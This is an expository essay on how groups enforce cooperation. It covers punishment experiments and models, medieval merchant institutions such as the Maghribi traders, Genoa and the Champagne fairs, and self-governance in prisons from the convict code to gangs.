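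Suppose ten people play and two give nothing. Four of the eight givers also punish, each paying 0.5 per cheat to take 1 from that cheat, so each cheat loses 4 and each punisher pays 1. The other four givers are second-order free-riders, who contribute to the common project but benefit from its enforcement without paying for it. Because they earn more than the punishers, people copy them, and eventually there may be too few punishers to deter cheating.

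Fining second-order free-riders as well works better under pool punishment than under peer punishment. When nobody cheats, peer punishers have nothing to do, so they can't be told apart from people who wouldn't punish. Under pool punishment, people have to pay their fee in every round, so anyone who stops paying can be identified even if nobody cheats. Suppose all ten people pay 0.5 to a central body, which fines each non-payer 1 for every person who does pay. Someone who stops paying saves 0.5 but is fined 9, because the other nine still pay.

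The fee reduces each person's gain from 2 to 1.5, so pool punishment is more secure but less profitable. In Sigmund and colleagues' 2010 evolutionary model, this trade-off determines which system spreads. Zhang and colleagues explain that if second-order free-riders escape fines, peer punishers prevail most of the time, with occasional collapses into cheating. If the central body fines them, pool punishers take over and stay in control.

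Both results require that people can stay out of the game for a small, safe income. If everyone has to play, cheats take over and nobody gains by being the first to contribute. When people can leave, they abandon a game full of cheats, and a few of them can later start cooperating again.

### Paying for a police force

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested these predictions on groups of five. In each round, players could contribute €0.50 to a fund that grew 3.1-fold and was divided among all participants. They could also stay out and receive €0.40. If everyone contributed and nobody spent money on punishment, each gained €1.05.

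In eight of the groups, players could use both kinds of punishment. Before they knew who had contributed, they could pay €0.50 to a central punisher, which the experimenters called "police". Afterwards they could punish cheats directly, paying €0.50 per cheat. Each payment of either kind took €1 from a cheat.

During the first ten rounds, contributors who did not punish faced no fines, and neither system was popular. For the next fifteen, they faced the same fines as cheats. Players then turned to the police, and in the last ten rounds a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5 per cent of the time. No group had three members use peer punishment in any of those ten rounds.

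Cheating fell, but so did average payoffs. In six other groups that had only pool punishment, fining non-payers reduced payoffs by about a third. Traulsen and colleagues note that players would have done better to switch from pool to peer punishment. But anyone who stopped paying into the pool would have faced fines from everyone who still paid.

Every group played without these fines first, so practice may explain part of the change. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving different rules to different groups. In Vienna, 238 students in 18 groups of 12 to 14 played 50 rounds of the mutual-aid game. In every round, players chose between no punishment, peer punishment, pool punishment and staying out, then played with those who had made the same choice. After each round they saw how many people had chosen each option and what they had earned.

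| | Pool fines only cheats | Pool also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on pool punishment | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Players choosing pool punishment in the first round | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing pool punishment in the last round | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions to contribute to mutual aid, all rounds | 49% | 88% |

When the pool fined only cheats, players who chose it rarely paid for it. They did so in only 54 of 1,149 decisions.

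Peer punishment lasted longer than the theory predicted. In the groups whose pool also fined non-payers, players who chose the peer game punished only 9 per cent of the time, yet this kept cheating there down to 16 per cent. Those who punished earned 3.78 per round, including the 3 that everyone received at the start, while contributors who left the punishing to others earned 4.77. Overall, players earned almost the same under the two systems, 4.49 with peer punishment and 4.46 with pool punishment. Occasional cheating and fines cost players in the peer game about as much as the fee cost those in the pool game.

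### Voting on central punishment

Communities can also choose an enforcement system together. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011) let groups of five choose one by majority vote. In each period, every member received 20 points and could put any number of them into a fund that doubled and paid out equally to all five. If everyone put in all their points, each ended with 40 instead of 20.

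Central punishment automatically fined members for each point they kept. It cost every member 2 points per period in some groups and 8 in others (10 and 40 per cent of the possible gain). Members earned 0.6 points more by keeping a point than by contributing it, so a fine of 0.8 per point was enough to deter free-riding. Some groups could use only a weaker fine of 0.4 per point. Under peer punishment, members could spend 1 point to take 4 from someone else.

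Most groups adopted central punishment when it cost 2 points and its fines were large enough to deter. When it cost 8, most preferred peer punishment. Purely self-interested players would have accepted either price, because an effective fine would raise their earnings from 20 points to 38 or 32. But these groups could achieve a good deal without central punishment. At a price of 8, peer punishment was better if it secured more than 60 per cent of the possible gain, after deducting what people spent on punishment and lost to it. At a price of 2, it had to secure more than 90 per cent.

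Most players were reluctant to allow peer punishment at first, but it became more popular as they gained experience. It seemed to work better when a group had voted for it than when the experimenters imposed it. Players who had been punished unfairly were more likely to vote for central punishment instead. In the published version, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) stress that groups surprisingly often chose peer punishment and made it work.

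*State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), a companion experiment, also let groups set the central fines themselves. Central punishment was popular when it had no up-front cost, but groups preferred peer punishment when that cost was moderate. With practice, groups learned to aim the fines at free-riders and make them large enough to deter free-riding. Central punishment let the majority set everyone's fines, so some people may have voted for peer punishment out of distrust of the majority rather than reluctance to pay.

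The table compares the price of central punishment in the four experiments with the gain from full cooperation.

| Experiment | Price as a share of the gain | Who decided | What they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 48% | Each player | Central, once non-payers faced fines |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25% | Each player | Central in most groups, but only if non-payers faced fines |
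| Markussen and colleagues | 10% | Majority vote | Central in most groups, if fines were large enough to deter |
| Markussen and colleagues | 40% | Majority vote | Peer in most groups |
| Kamei and colleagues | None | Majority vote | Central was popular |
| Kamei and colleagues | Moderate | Majority vote | Peer was more popular |

Players in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment still supported the police at a price of 48 per cent, while a price of 40 per cent put off most groups in Markussen and colleagues' experiment. This may be because a group that votes can reject an expensive system for everyone at once, whereas someone who stops paying alone faces a fine. People may therefore keep paying for central enforcement that they would vote against. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

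Growth could also change how a group votes. At 8 per person, central punishment costs a group of five 40 in total. If that whole cost were fixed, 20 people would pay only 2 each. Markussen and colleagues used only groups of five, so their experiment cannot show whether peer punishment would still work well enough among 20 people to compete with central punishment at that price.

### From a dozen people to a society

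None of these experiments had more than 14 people in a group. Experiments with groups of this size, or of a few dozen, can show whether people will pay to punish, how they respond to one another's punishment and what price they will accept for central enforcement. We can learn much less from them about how a large society finds out who cheated. In all these experiments, the experimenters supplied accurate information for free.

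Kamei's largest groups had ten bystanders, all of whom knew exactly what each player had done. If a town had 1,000 bystanders but only ten of them heard about each act of cheating, the best guess would be that a cheat faced ten punishers, not 1,000. Kamei acknowledges that the experiment cannot predict what 50 or 100 bystanders would do, partly because spreading the news to them might take resources.

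The experimenters also guaranteed that central punishment worked. The "police" had no staff who could be idle or take bribes, and cheats could not take revenge on a particular punisher. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out corruption and retaliation to compare ideal versions of the two systems. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much people want an honest police force than of whether they could create one.

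### How many people must pay

Evolutionary models can deal with much larger groups. In *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024) ask how many people must support a central punisher before everyone does. Groups of N people form at random from an infinite population and play the mutual-aid game. A group can have a central punisher only if at least a share ζ of its members pay for it.

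Each payer spends γ if the number of payers is no higher than this minimum. If more people pay, they split the same total cost. When everyone pays, each person's share is γζ. The punisher then fines each cheat β, and fines those who contribute to mutual aid but not to enforcement a smaller amount, αβ. If a contribution to mutual aid costs c, universal payment is stable when

γζ < αβ and c + γζ < β.

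In other words, supporting the punisher must cost less than the fine for not supporting it, and contributing to both must cost less than the fine for cheating. Suppose c is 1, β is 3, α is 0.2, ζ is 0.2 and γ is 1.5. Each person then pays 0.3 for enforcement, which is less than the fine of 0.6 for not paying. If payers did not split the cost, each would pay 1.5, so people would do better to stop paying and accept the fine.

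Universal cheating is also stable, because a lone payer spends money without getting a punisher. If everyone else cheats at the start, everyone in a very large group ends up paying when the initial share of payers is above a threshold, the larger of ζ and γζ/(β − c), and cheating takes over when it is below. The table gives thresholds calculated from Ishikawa and Fontanari's formulas, using the same values of c, β and ζ.

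| Contribution to enforcement, γ | Threshold when N = 10 | Threshold when N = 50 | Threshold when N is very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| 4 | 43% | 40% | 40% |

The threshold rises with group size when the contribution is small and falls when it is large. This happens because chance matters more in small groups. Suppose 15 per cent of the population are payers, which is below the 20 per cent that a group needs. Some groups of ten will still have two payers by chance, so some cheats pay fines. A very large group will almost never have enough payers. If 22 per cent are payers, some small groups will fall short by chance, while nearly every large one will have a punisher. In large groups, the effect of size reverses at γ = β/2 − c, which is 0.5 in this example.

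Second-order free-riders are harder to win over than cheats because they face smaller fines. If γ is 1.5 and everyone who does not support the punisher still contributes to mutual aid, about half the population must be payers at the start. This threshold is 50.6 per cent for groups of ten and 50 per cent for very large groups, so it barely depends on group size.

Larger groups save nothing on enforcement in this model because the number of payers they need grows in proportion to N. If the cost were fixed, so that ten payers could fund a punisher for a group of any size, the threshold with γ at 1.5 would fall from 23 per cent in a group of 50 to about 1 per cent in a group of 1,000.

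### Who can punish whom

Peer punishment also gets easier in large groups if everyone can punish everyone else. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, start from a model in which every contributor fines every cheat in a group of N. Let f be the fine, k the cost of imposing it and r the factor by which the common fund multiplies contributions of 1. Cooperation spreads if the initial share of contributors is above

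[(N − 1)k + 1 − r/N] / [(N − 1)(f + k)].

If k is 0.1, f is 0.3 and r is 2, this threshold is 62.5 per cent in a group of five, 30 per cent in a group of 50 and close to 25 per cent in a very large one. It falls because a cheat never gains more than 1, while more people impose fines in a larger group. Larger groups therefore have the same advantage in the model as in Kamei's experiment. The model also assumes that every contributor can identify every cheat and is willing to punish them all, which rules out second-order free-riding.

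Feng and colleagues then divide the population into two sections whose members punish only cheats from the other section, much as managers and staff might hold each other to account. Cooperation can last if the two sections punish equally hard. If one punishes less, cheats in the other section have an advantage, which can undermine cooperation in both.

A population can also grow without people having more neighbours. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) simulates up to 1.44 million players on a grid, where each plays only in groups of five neighbours. Some punishers double both their fines and their spending in groups where at least half the members contribute. Because they spend less where cheats dominate and more where cheats are more likely to change, they can eliminate cheating with a basic fine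 about 15 per cent lower than uniform punishment requires.

This figure probably overstates the saving. If the basic fine is 15 per cent lower, the doubled fine is 70 per cent higher than the uniform one, and it costs twice as much to impose as the basic fine. A lower threshold for the basic fine therefore does not necessarily reduce punishers' total spending.

### Guards or users

People who share a fishery or a forest can watch one another or pay guards. In *Guards vs Vigilantes*, Breen and Tavoni compare the two in an evolutionary model where some users take more than their share. In one version, some of the restrained users also give up part of their payoff to punish over-users. In the other, guards don't harvest and live on a tax the users pay.

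Suppose over-use brings a person an extra 10 per period, and each enforcer fines each over-user 0.5. Users who police themselves need 20 enforcers, or 20 per cent of a community of 100. Only 17 paid guards are needed, funded by a 17 per cent tax, because the tax takes part of the extra income from over-use. The tax also keeps guards in place when nobody breaks the rules. If guards become scarce, each earns more, which attracts others to the job. Unpaid enforcers have no such reward, so their number can fall unnoticed.

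In a community of 1,000, 20 enforcers would still be enough. The advantage of guards would almost disappear, because a tax of 2 per cent barely reduces the gain from over-use. This assumes that each enforcer can still catch every over-user, which becomes less realistic as the community grows.

A community that pays guards can end up with everyone over-using the resource while still paying for enforcement that does not work. This outcome cannot persist when users police themselves, because those who punish earn less than those who don't and eventually give up. Guards can carry on because they are paid a share of the excessive harvest. If over-users take 1.5 times as much as restrained users and the tax is 17 per cent, Breen and Tavoni's condition implies that this outcome is stable when a fine costs the over-user more than about 1.7 times what it costs the guard. In the experiments described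 above, that ratio was between 2 and 4 for peer punishment.

In the model, the number of guards depends only on what they earn, and everyone pays the tax. In a real community, members might evade the tax, which would leave too few guards, or the community might limit the number of guards and dismiss those who fail to stop over-use.

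## Evidence from medieval merchants

Economists developed some of the models of community enforcement to explain how medieval merchants could trust people in distant ports. A merchant who stayed at home relied on an agent abroad to sell his goods and send back the money. The agent could disappear with the goods, neglect them or report a lower price than he had received, and the merchant could not see what had happened.

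### The Maghribi traders and their agents

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Much of their correspondence survives in the Cairo Geniza, a collection of old papers kept by a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. The economist Avner Greif concluded from this collection that the traders controlled their agents through a "coalition", whose members told one another about agents' conduct and would not employ an agent who had cheated another member. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) models this arrangement.

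*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) explains why merchants in the model have a selfish reason to join the boycott. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an agent can steal goods worth 10. If he is honest, he receives a wage each period, measured as the amount above what he could earn in other work. His δ is 0.9, and each period his job has a 20 per cent chance of ending through no fault of his own. An agent looking for work has a 50 per cent chance of finding it in any period. The table shows the lowest wage that keeps him honest.

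| Agent | Lowest wage |
|---|---|
| Any agent, if only the victim punishes | 6.4 |
| Agent with a good name, if all merchants shun cheats | 1.2 |
| Known cheat, if all other merchants shun him | 2.8 |

When only the victim punishes a cheat, the cheat soon finds another employer, so merchants must pay agents a high wage to keep them honest. A much lower wage is enough if everyone shuns cheats. A merchant who hired a known cheat would then have to pay him 2.8, because a man who cannot expect another job has less to lose by stealing. An agent with a good name is cheaper, so merchants avoid cheats even if nobody punishes those who employ them. This assumes that merchants can easily replace an agent.

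An outsider also needs 2.8, since no other member will hire him later. He is worth employing only if he brings in at least 1.6 more per period than a member would. Greif uses this to explain why the Maghribis rarely used outsiders, although they lived in an open society where people of different faiths often did business together.

None of these wages depends on the number of merchants. A larger group would have to pay more only if its members were less likely to hear about past cheating.

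### Contracts and courts in Genoa

In Greif's account, the Genoese merchants of the twelfth century did not share news about agents in this way, and a merchant who had not been cheated had no reason to punish. The Genoese relied on bilateral enforcement and supported it with contracts and courts. If a court in the example recovers the stolen 10 in four cases out of five, the expected gain from stealing falls to 2, and the lowest wage that keeps an agent honest falls from 6.4 to 1.3. This holds for any agent the court can reach, including one whom no other merchant knows.

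Genoa's court records from the twelfth and thirteenth centuries are lost, but notaries' registers give some idea of what the courts did. In one document, a witness answers questions about prices in the overseas market where an agent had worked. In another, the city's consuls authorise a forced sale of goods to repay a loan. Wives co-signed some agency contracts so that creditors could also claim the wives' property.

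Italian merchants of the thirteenth century also formed family firms, which pooled their capital permanently and employed agents from outside the family for long periods. Greif argues that this made sense where only the employer punished cheating, because a longer job gives the agent more to lose. If the chance of losing the job in the example falls from 20 to 5 per cent, the lowest wage falls by 0.7 when only the employer punishes cheating and by 0.1 when everyone does. The Maghribis had less to gain from such firms and usually kept separate accounts even within a family.

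The Maghribis also encouraged honesty by hiring fellow merchants as agents. A merchant who cheated while serving as an agent put his own business at risk, because people who owed him money might refuse to pay. Greif finds that 71 per cent of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly in the records were both merchants and agents, compared with 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa.

### What happened when trade expanded

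Military and political changes in the Mediterranean opened new areas to trade. Dixit explains that the Maghribis then had to find other Maghribis to act for them in each new place, which became increasingly difficult. The Genoese could instead make an enforceable contract with a stranger.

Greif's figures fit this account. Only about 2 per cent of the Maghribis' agents were Muslim, while non-Genoese carried or received at least 18 per cent of what Genoese merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The figures are not exactly comparable, since the first covers only Muslims and the second covers everyone from outside Genoa. But Greif also notes that the Maghribis seldom used Jewish agents from Christian Europe, Byzantium or Muslim Spain.

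Social distance hindered the Maghribi merchants' expansion more than population growth did. Two of the leading merchants had more than 550 associates between them over the eleventh century, and letters condemning a trader could travel from Fustat to Tunisia, half the length of the Mediterranean. Expansion was hard because it required agents in new places who expected other Maghribis to employ them later. Marriage could reduce this distance. Some Maghribis married into Jewish trading families in Egypt and could then move more of their business to the Syrian coast, where those families already traded.

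Greif argues that the Genoese system may have had an advantage in the long run, because people who could not rely on a coalition had more reason to develop courts that also served strangers. He does not claim that the system was more efficient at the time. In the eleventh century, markets in the Muslim Mediterranean were more developed than anywhere in Latin Europe.

### The dispute over the documents

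The economists Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, deny that the coalition existed. They accept that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements, but argue that this network had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. They also argue that the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

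Part of the dispute is about how to read individual letters. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. He complained that a former business associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would trade with him. Edwards and Ogilvie say that his accusers made the charge in a court of law and that the damage to his reputation only added to legal sanctions. Greif replies that the word they read as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered. He also cites the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. If so, people he had not harmed still avoided him after he cleared his name.

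The second case, from around 1040, involved both law and reputation. A merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. The merchant appealed to a Jewish court several times without success and threatened to publicise the matter among Jewish communities "in east and west". After a power of attorney reached Tunisia, people there turned against Yaḥyā and withheld money they owed him. Edwards and Ogilvie see this as a legal system enforcing an agency agreement. Greif points out that the other traders withheld their payments and that no court forced Yaḥyā to pay. The court seems to have helped mainly by making the accusation public, as in the models where neighbours learn from courts whom to avoid.

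Greif also finds at most four legal disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, none of which went before a Muslim court. In one collection of 745 documents, at most six are court records of trade disputes. About three-quarters of agency relationships were "formal friendships", in which merchants acted for each other without pay and had little legal protection.

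Edwards and Ogilvie answer that such counts cannot measure how much the traders used courts, because Muslim courts used documents in Arabic script, which were less likely to end up in a store meant for Hebrew writing. Greif replies that the Geniza contains many documents in Arabic script, and that merchants would have mentioned lawsuits against agents in their letters, which are full of other business news.

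Even a complete set of records would not settle the matter, because lawsuits are rare both when courts are so effective that nobody dares to cheat and when they are so weak that nobody bothers to sue. Greif makes this point, so he relies more on evidence that the Jewish courts were weak. They could not force anyone to stand trial, and they did not award damages or charge interest on late payments. In 1085 one merchant was still pursuing a partner who had avoided him since about 1075.

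Edwards and Ogilvie themselves accept a version of the claim that cheating damaged an agent's reputation with people other than the victim, so that claim survives the dispute. Goldberg's *Making Reputation Work* (2011) re-examined the merchants' use of law and reputation, and Greif quotes her conclusion that the evidence for reputation's role "cannot be so easily dismissed". The claim that the merchants formed a closed group with a fixed membership is harder to defend, but reputation can work without one if enough later employers hear about the cheating and care about it. Bernstein's *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)* similarly treats the coalition as a social network of clusters and the bridges between them.

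The contrast with Genoa is less secure. Most of the Maghribi evidence comes from private letters, while most of the early Genoese evidence comes from notaries, whose job was to write contracts. Greif points to a Genoese family archive with thousands of letters, none of which gave outsiders information about a deal. But those letters date from the sixteenth century, about 500 years after the Maghribi ones.

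Greif attributes the difference between the two groups to culture. He argues that the Maghribis expected collective punishment because both Muslim and Jewish thought made people responsible for one another's conduct, while Christian thought in Genoa centred on the individual. But the Maghribis were also an immigrant religious minority without a government of their own, while the Genoese had a city government they could use to build commercial courts. Greif notes that the Genoese punished bilaterally even when their courts worked badly, which suggests that state power does not fully explain the difference. With only two groups to compare, it is hard to say how much of the remaining difference was due to culture.

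### A judge without police

At the Champagne fairs in what is now north-eastern France, merchants from all over western Europe met to trade cloth, wool and spices. By 1190 there were six fairs a year in four towns, each lasting about six weeks, so the market was almost continuous. A merchant could sell bad cloth at one fair and never return. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a model, inspired by the fairs, in which a judge who cannot force anyone to comply still keeps traders honest.

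The model makes dealings as impersonal as possible by assuming infinitely many traders, no two of whom ever meet twice. Before each deal, a trader can pay the judge a fee, Q, to find out whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. After the deal, a trader who paid the fee and was cheated can complain to the judge, at a cost of C. The judge investigates and orders the cheat to pay compensation, J. The cheat can refuse, but the judge then records the judgment as unpaid, and nobody who checks the record will deal honestly with that person again.

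Each step must be worthwhile for the person who takes it. For the weaver and the farmer, suppose that Q is 0.2, C is 2 and δ is 0.95. Honest deals are then worth 1.8 per period after the fee, so the weaver's future trade is worth 19 × 1.8, or 34.2.

| Step | Why it pays | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer checks the weaver's record | Without a check he cannot complain, so the weaver would cheat him | Q is less than 2 |
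| The weaver is honest | Compensation would cost him at least what cheating gains | J is at least 1 |
| The farmer complains if cheated | Compensation covers the cost of complaining | J is at least 2 |
| The weaver pays compensation | Refusing would end his future trade | J is at most 34.2 |

Any compensation between 2 and 34.2 therefore works. Below 2, victims would not complain, and the judge would never hear about the cheating. Above 34.2, cheats would refuse to pay, so victims would again have no reason to complain.

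The system can withstand much worse conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating brings in seven times as much as an honest deal, and a complaint costs three times what an honest deal earns. The fee takes a third of the profit from each deal, and half of any compensation is lost in the transfer. A δ of 0.9 is still enough to keep everyone honest.

When everyone is honest, nobody complains or pays compensation, so the only cost is the fee. In the example, the fee is 0.2 per person at any population size. Spreading news to everybody, as in an earlier example, would cost each person 0.003N, so the judge would be cheaper in any population of more than 66. If part of the fee pays for a record office with a fixed cost, the fee per person falls as the population grows.

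Even with a judge, enforcement still depends on the community, since the threat is that other traders will refuse to deal with a cheat. The judge makes this possible in a large community by giving each trader the one fact he needs about his next partner. Traders also have their own reason to pay for this information, because only those who have checked can complain. In the models of news and gossip, by contrast, people may leave informing others to someone else.

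### The courts at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues wrote that merchants developed their own law "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts". Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) argue in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* that the historical record does not support this for the Champagne fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who later held a court throughout each fair. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

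Merchants could also choose between jurisdictions. Town courts heard some cases and depended on fees for their regular income, so they had a reason to attract foreign merchants. A priory in Provins had jurisdiction over that town for the first seven days of its autumn fair, and the priory's court was so popular that it usually sat until midnight on the last day. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that competition between courts encouraged impartial judgments.

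Part of the model still holds despite this objection. Milgrom and colleagues allowed for the judge to be a local official, and suggested that the local lord could appoint honest judges and tax the deals they registered. They were mainly concerned with merchants who had gone home, beyond the reach of the fairs' police. The public authorities used exclusion against people they could not otherwise reach. When a toll-keeper in Artois imprisoned a merchant on his way to the fairs in the 1280s, the wardens threatened to close the fairs to everyone from Artois.

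The fairs thus seem to have combined coercion within Champagne with exclusion beyond it. There is less evidence that merchants asked a judge about a partner's record before each deal, as the model requires. Milgrom and colleagues mention ostracism in their outline of the history but give no example of such a check.

The later history of the fairs also points to state power rather than population. Taxes from five of the six fairs brought in about 5,800 livres around 1275 and 8,383 in 1296, then only 3,320 in 1298–9. New taxes between 1292 and 1296 may have inflated the peak, but receipts in 1298–9 were also well below those of around 1275. Population growth could hardly have caused such a sudden fall. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute both the rise and the decline to the policies of the authorities. The fairs made the counts rich, so the counts had protected all merchants on equal terms, but this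 changed after Champagne came under the French crown in 1285.

Masten and Prüfer, who modelled communities and courts together, offer another explanation for the shift from merchants' law to state courts in Europe as a whole. They suggest that better ships made long-distance trade cheaper and safer, which changed the kinds of deals merchants made. This favoured community enforcement at first and courts later, even without any change in the quality of government. They note that community enforcement persisted in China and India despite comparatively strong and unified governments, so a powerful state does not automatically displace it. But their explanation does not fit every route. According to research that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, moving trade between Italy and Flanders from land to sea raised transport costs, partly because the sea route from Venice to Bruges was about five times as long.

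### Towns that answered for their members' debts

Many medieval towns had courts that could seize property, but a local court had little reason to rule against a neighbour in favour of a foreigner. Greif argues that the "community responsibility system" gave local courts a reason to do so. Suppose a merchant from Genoa fails to pay a merchant from Florence. The Florentine first asks the Genoese court for compensation. If that court refuses, the court in Florence imprisons any Genoese merchants it can find and seizes their goods to cover the debt. Genoa can protect its merchants only by making the debtor pay or by giving up trade with Florence.

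Two strangers can then trade even if they will never meet again and know nothing about each other's reputations. The creditor only needs to know which town the debtor comes from. The lasting relationship is between the towns, which deal with each other in every period, like the fixed pair in the simplest model.

Growth strengthens this relationship in one way. If a town has 30 merchants who each gain 2 per period from trade with another town, and the discount factor δ is 0.95, ending that trade would cost them 1,140 in present value. The town would rather make a member pay a debt of 100 than lose the trade. With 3,000 merchants the loss would be 114,000, so the town has even more reason to provide justice.

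Greif nevertheless thinks that the growth of towns and trade undermined the system. The example suggests two ways this could happen. A creditor can easily check whether a visitor belongs to a town with 30 merchants, because any of the other merchants there would know him. A cheat from a town with 3,000 could more easily claim to come from somewhere else. Merchants in a large town also have less reason to watch one another. If they share a seized debt of 100 equally, each loses 3.3 in the small town and 0.03 in the large one.

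Disputes also become more frequent. If one merchant in a hundred defaults in each period, the small town has a default about every three periods and the large one has 30 per period. If each default stopped trade between the two towns, the large town would hardly trade at all. But if the creditor's town seized only what was owed, the average loss would be 1 per merchant per period in both towns. Growth therefore does much more damage when towns respond to a default by stopping trade than when they only recover the debt.

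Differences among merchants add to the strain. Merchants who always pay their debts bear the same share of these losses as those who often default, so they would prefer each person to answer only for himself. This matters little when all the merchants are equally reliable, but it causes conflict as a growing town attracts people with different businesses and habits.

Population growth therefore matters more in this case than in the other two, at least in theory, but it is less clear how far the system operated in practice. Greif treats the Champagne fairs as a prime example, but Edwards and Ogilvie find that public institutions enforced contracts there. They do describe threats against whole communities. In 1242–3, after Piacenzans had robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims were compensated. In 1221 he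 agreed to ban Flemish merchants if the countess of Flanders failed to repay a loan. These threats show that people at the time thought it useful to hold a whole community responsible. But a territorial ruler made them, and neither case involved an ordinary debt between merchants of two towns.

Even if growth did undermine collective responsibility, it could not by itself provide a replacement. Greif argues that the limits of informal enforcement in Europe created demand for better law, but that political institutions determined whether anyone supplied it.

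## Evidence from prisons, forest councils and modern trade

Prisons make it easier to see whether informal enforcement changes as a population grows, because officials count inmates every day, while the exact size of most medieval trading communities is unknown. In *Covenants without the Sword?*, Skarbek (2016) used ethnographies, interviews and official reports to compare how prisoners in several countries keep order among themselves.

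Prisons are a hard test for informal enforcement. Prisoners cannot leave or choose whom they live with, and on average they are less patient than other people. They still need a way to deter cheating, because many of them trade drugs and other banned goods, and officials will not enforce debts from those trades.

### From the convict code to gangs

Until the 1960s, men in California's prisons relied on the "convict code", a set of norms that forbade lying, stealing and failing to pay debts. A man who kept to the code could expect other prisoners to support him. They gossiped about those who broke it, shunned them, stopped protecting them and sometimes attacked them. Nobody was in charge of enforcing the code, and men belonged only to loose groups that they could leave. This was community enforcement based on each man's own reputation.

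California had a few thousand prisoners in the 1940s and more than 170,000 in 2006. The number of prisons rose from 4 in 1945 to 35 in 2015. The early figures imply roughly a thousand prisoners per prison, compared with an average of 5,200 in 2006. Many prisoners also served their sentences in several prisons, so they met more people than these averages suggest. News of a man's conduct therefore had to travel between distant sites.

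As the population grew, violence became more frequent and men formed gangs to protect themselves. Gangs now serve much of the purpose that the code used to serve. Their leaders settle disputes, issue written rules, keep records of troublemakers and give new arrivals questionnaires. They also ask gang members in other prisons whether a newcomer is in good standing.

### Groups that answer for their members

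Every man in these prisons has to affiliate with a gang or a broader ethnic group, which is responsible for his debts and behaviour, much as medieval towns were responsible for their merchants. If a man buys drugs on credit from a member of another gang and does not pay, his own gang may pay for him, beat him until the creditors are satisfied, or make him work off the debt, perhaps by attacking someone for the creditors.

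This greatly reduces what people need to know. In a prison of 5,200, a lender who relied on individual reputations would have to know those of 5,199 other men. If the men were divided, for illustration, into ten gangs of 520, he would need to know only the ten gangs' reputations and which gang the borrower belonged to. Each gang's leaders would watch 520 men, fewer than there were in a typical prison under the convict code.

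Gangs are therefore an intermediate form between community and legal enforcement. As in a legal system, specialists punish cheats and can use force. But no single authority governs all the gangs, and each gang punishes mainly its own members, to maintain its dealings with the others.

The leaders also have a selfish reason to keep order. When prisoners fight, officials lock down whole cell blocks and confine all members of the racial groups involved, which stops the drug trade. One former prisoner handed over a member of his own group for a beating because of a large drug debt. Otherwise, he explained, everyone would have fought, "which is bad for business and bad for us". This gives leaders the kind of stake that keeps enforcers honest in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

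For collective responsibility to work, strangers must be able to tell which group a man belongs to. Gang membership is therefore permanent, and nobody can belong to two gangs. Skarbek argues that the need to identify a man's group also helps explain why racial segregation is more serious in California's prisons today than it was in the 1940s and 1950s. A prisoner's race is harder to disguise than a medieval merchant's home town. Groups also refuse to admit men who would be a burden to take responsibility for, such as sex offenders.

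### Small and large prisons elsewhere

California's prisons changed in many ways over these decades, so Skarbek also compares them with prisons in other places.

| Prisons | Average number of prisoners | How prisoners keep order |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 88 | Individuals shun those they dislike or fear |
| England and Wales, 2015 | 710 | Individual reputation, no dominant gangs |
| San Pedro, Bolivia (one prison) | About 1,500 | Elected committees in eight housing sections |
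| California, 2006 | 5,200 | Gangs that answer for their members (in men's prisons) |

The English comparison fits the theory well. In 2015 the largest prison in England and Wales held fewer than 1,700 people, while the smallest men's prison in California held 2,160. The sociologist Coretta Phillips spent 1,079 hours in two English prisons of about 600 people each and interviewed 110 prisoners, who firmly denied that there were organised gangs. If two men fought, other prisoners treated it as a matter between the two, whereas in California a fight between members of different groups would involve everyone in both groups.

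Skarbek told Asterisk, in *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, that South Carolina's prison system is much smaller than California's and has no comparable dominant gangs. He said order in South Carolina's prisons resembles the old convict code.

Women's prisons help separate the effect of population size from that of ethnic diversity. In 2015 California had about 5,400 female prisoners and more than 127,000 male ones. Among both women and men, two randomly chosen prisoners had about a 70 per cent chance of belonging to different ethnic groups. But the women did not form gangs or segregate themselves by race. Many joined small "families" whose members looked after newcomers and taught them the rules, and a woman could have ties to several families.

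Men and women may organise themselves differently for other reasons. Skarbek points out that women in prison are not less violent than men. In England and Wales, they assault each other about twice as often. This makes it less likely that women avoid gangs because they are peaceful, but it does not rule out other differences between the sexes.

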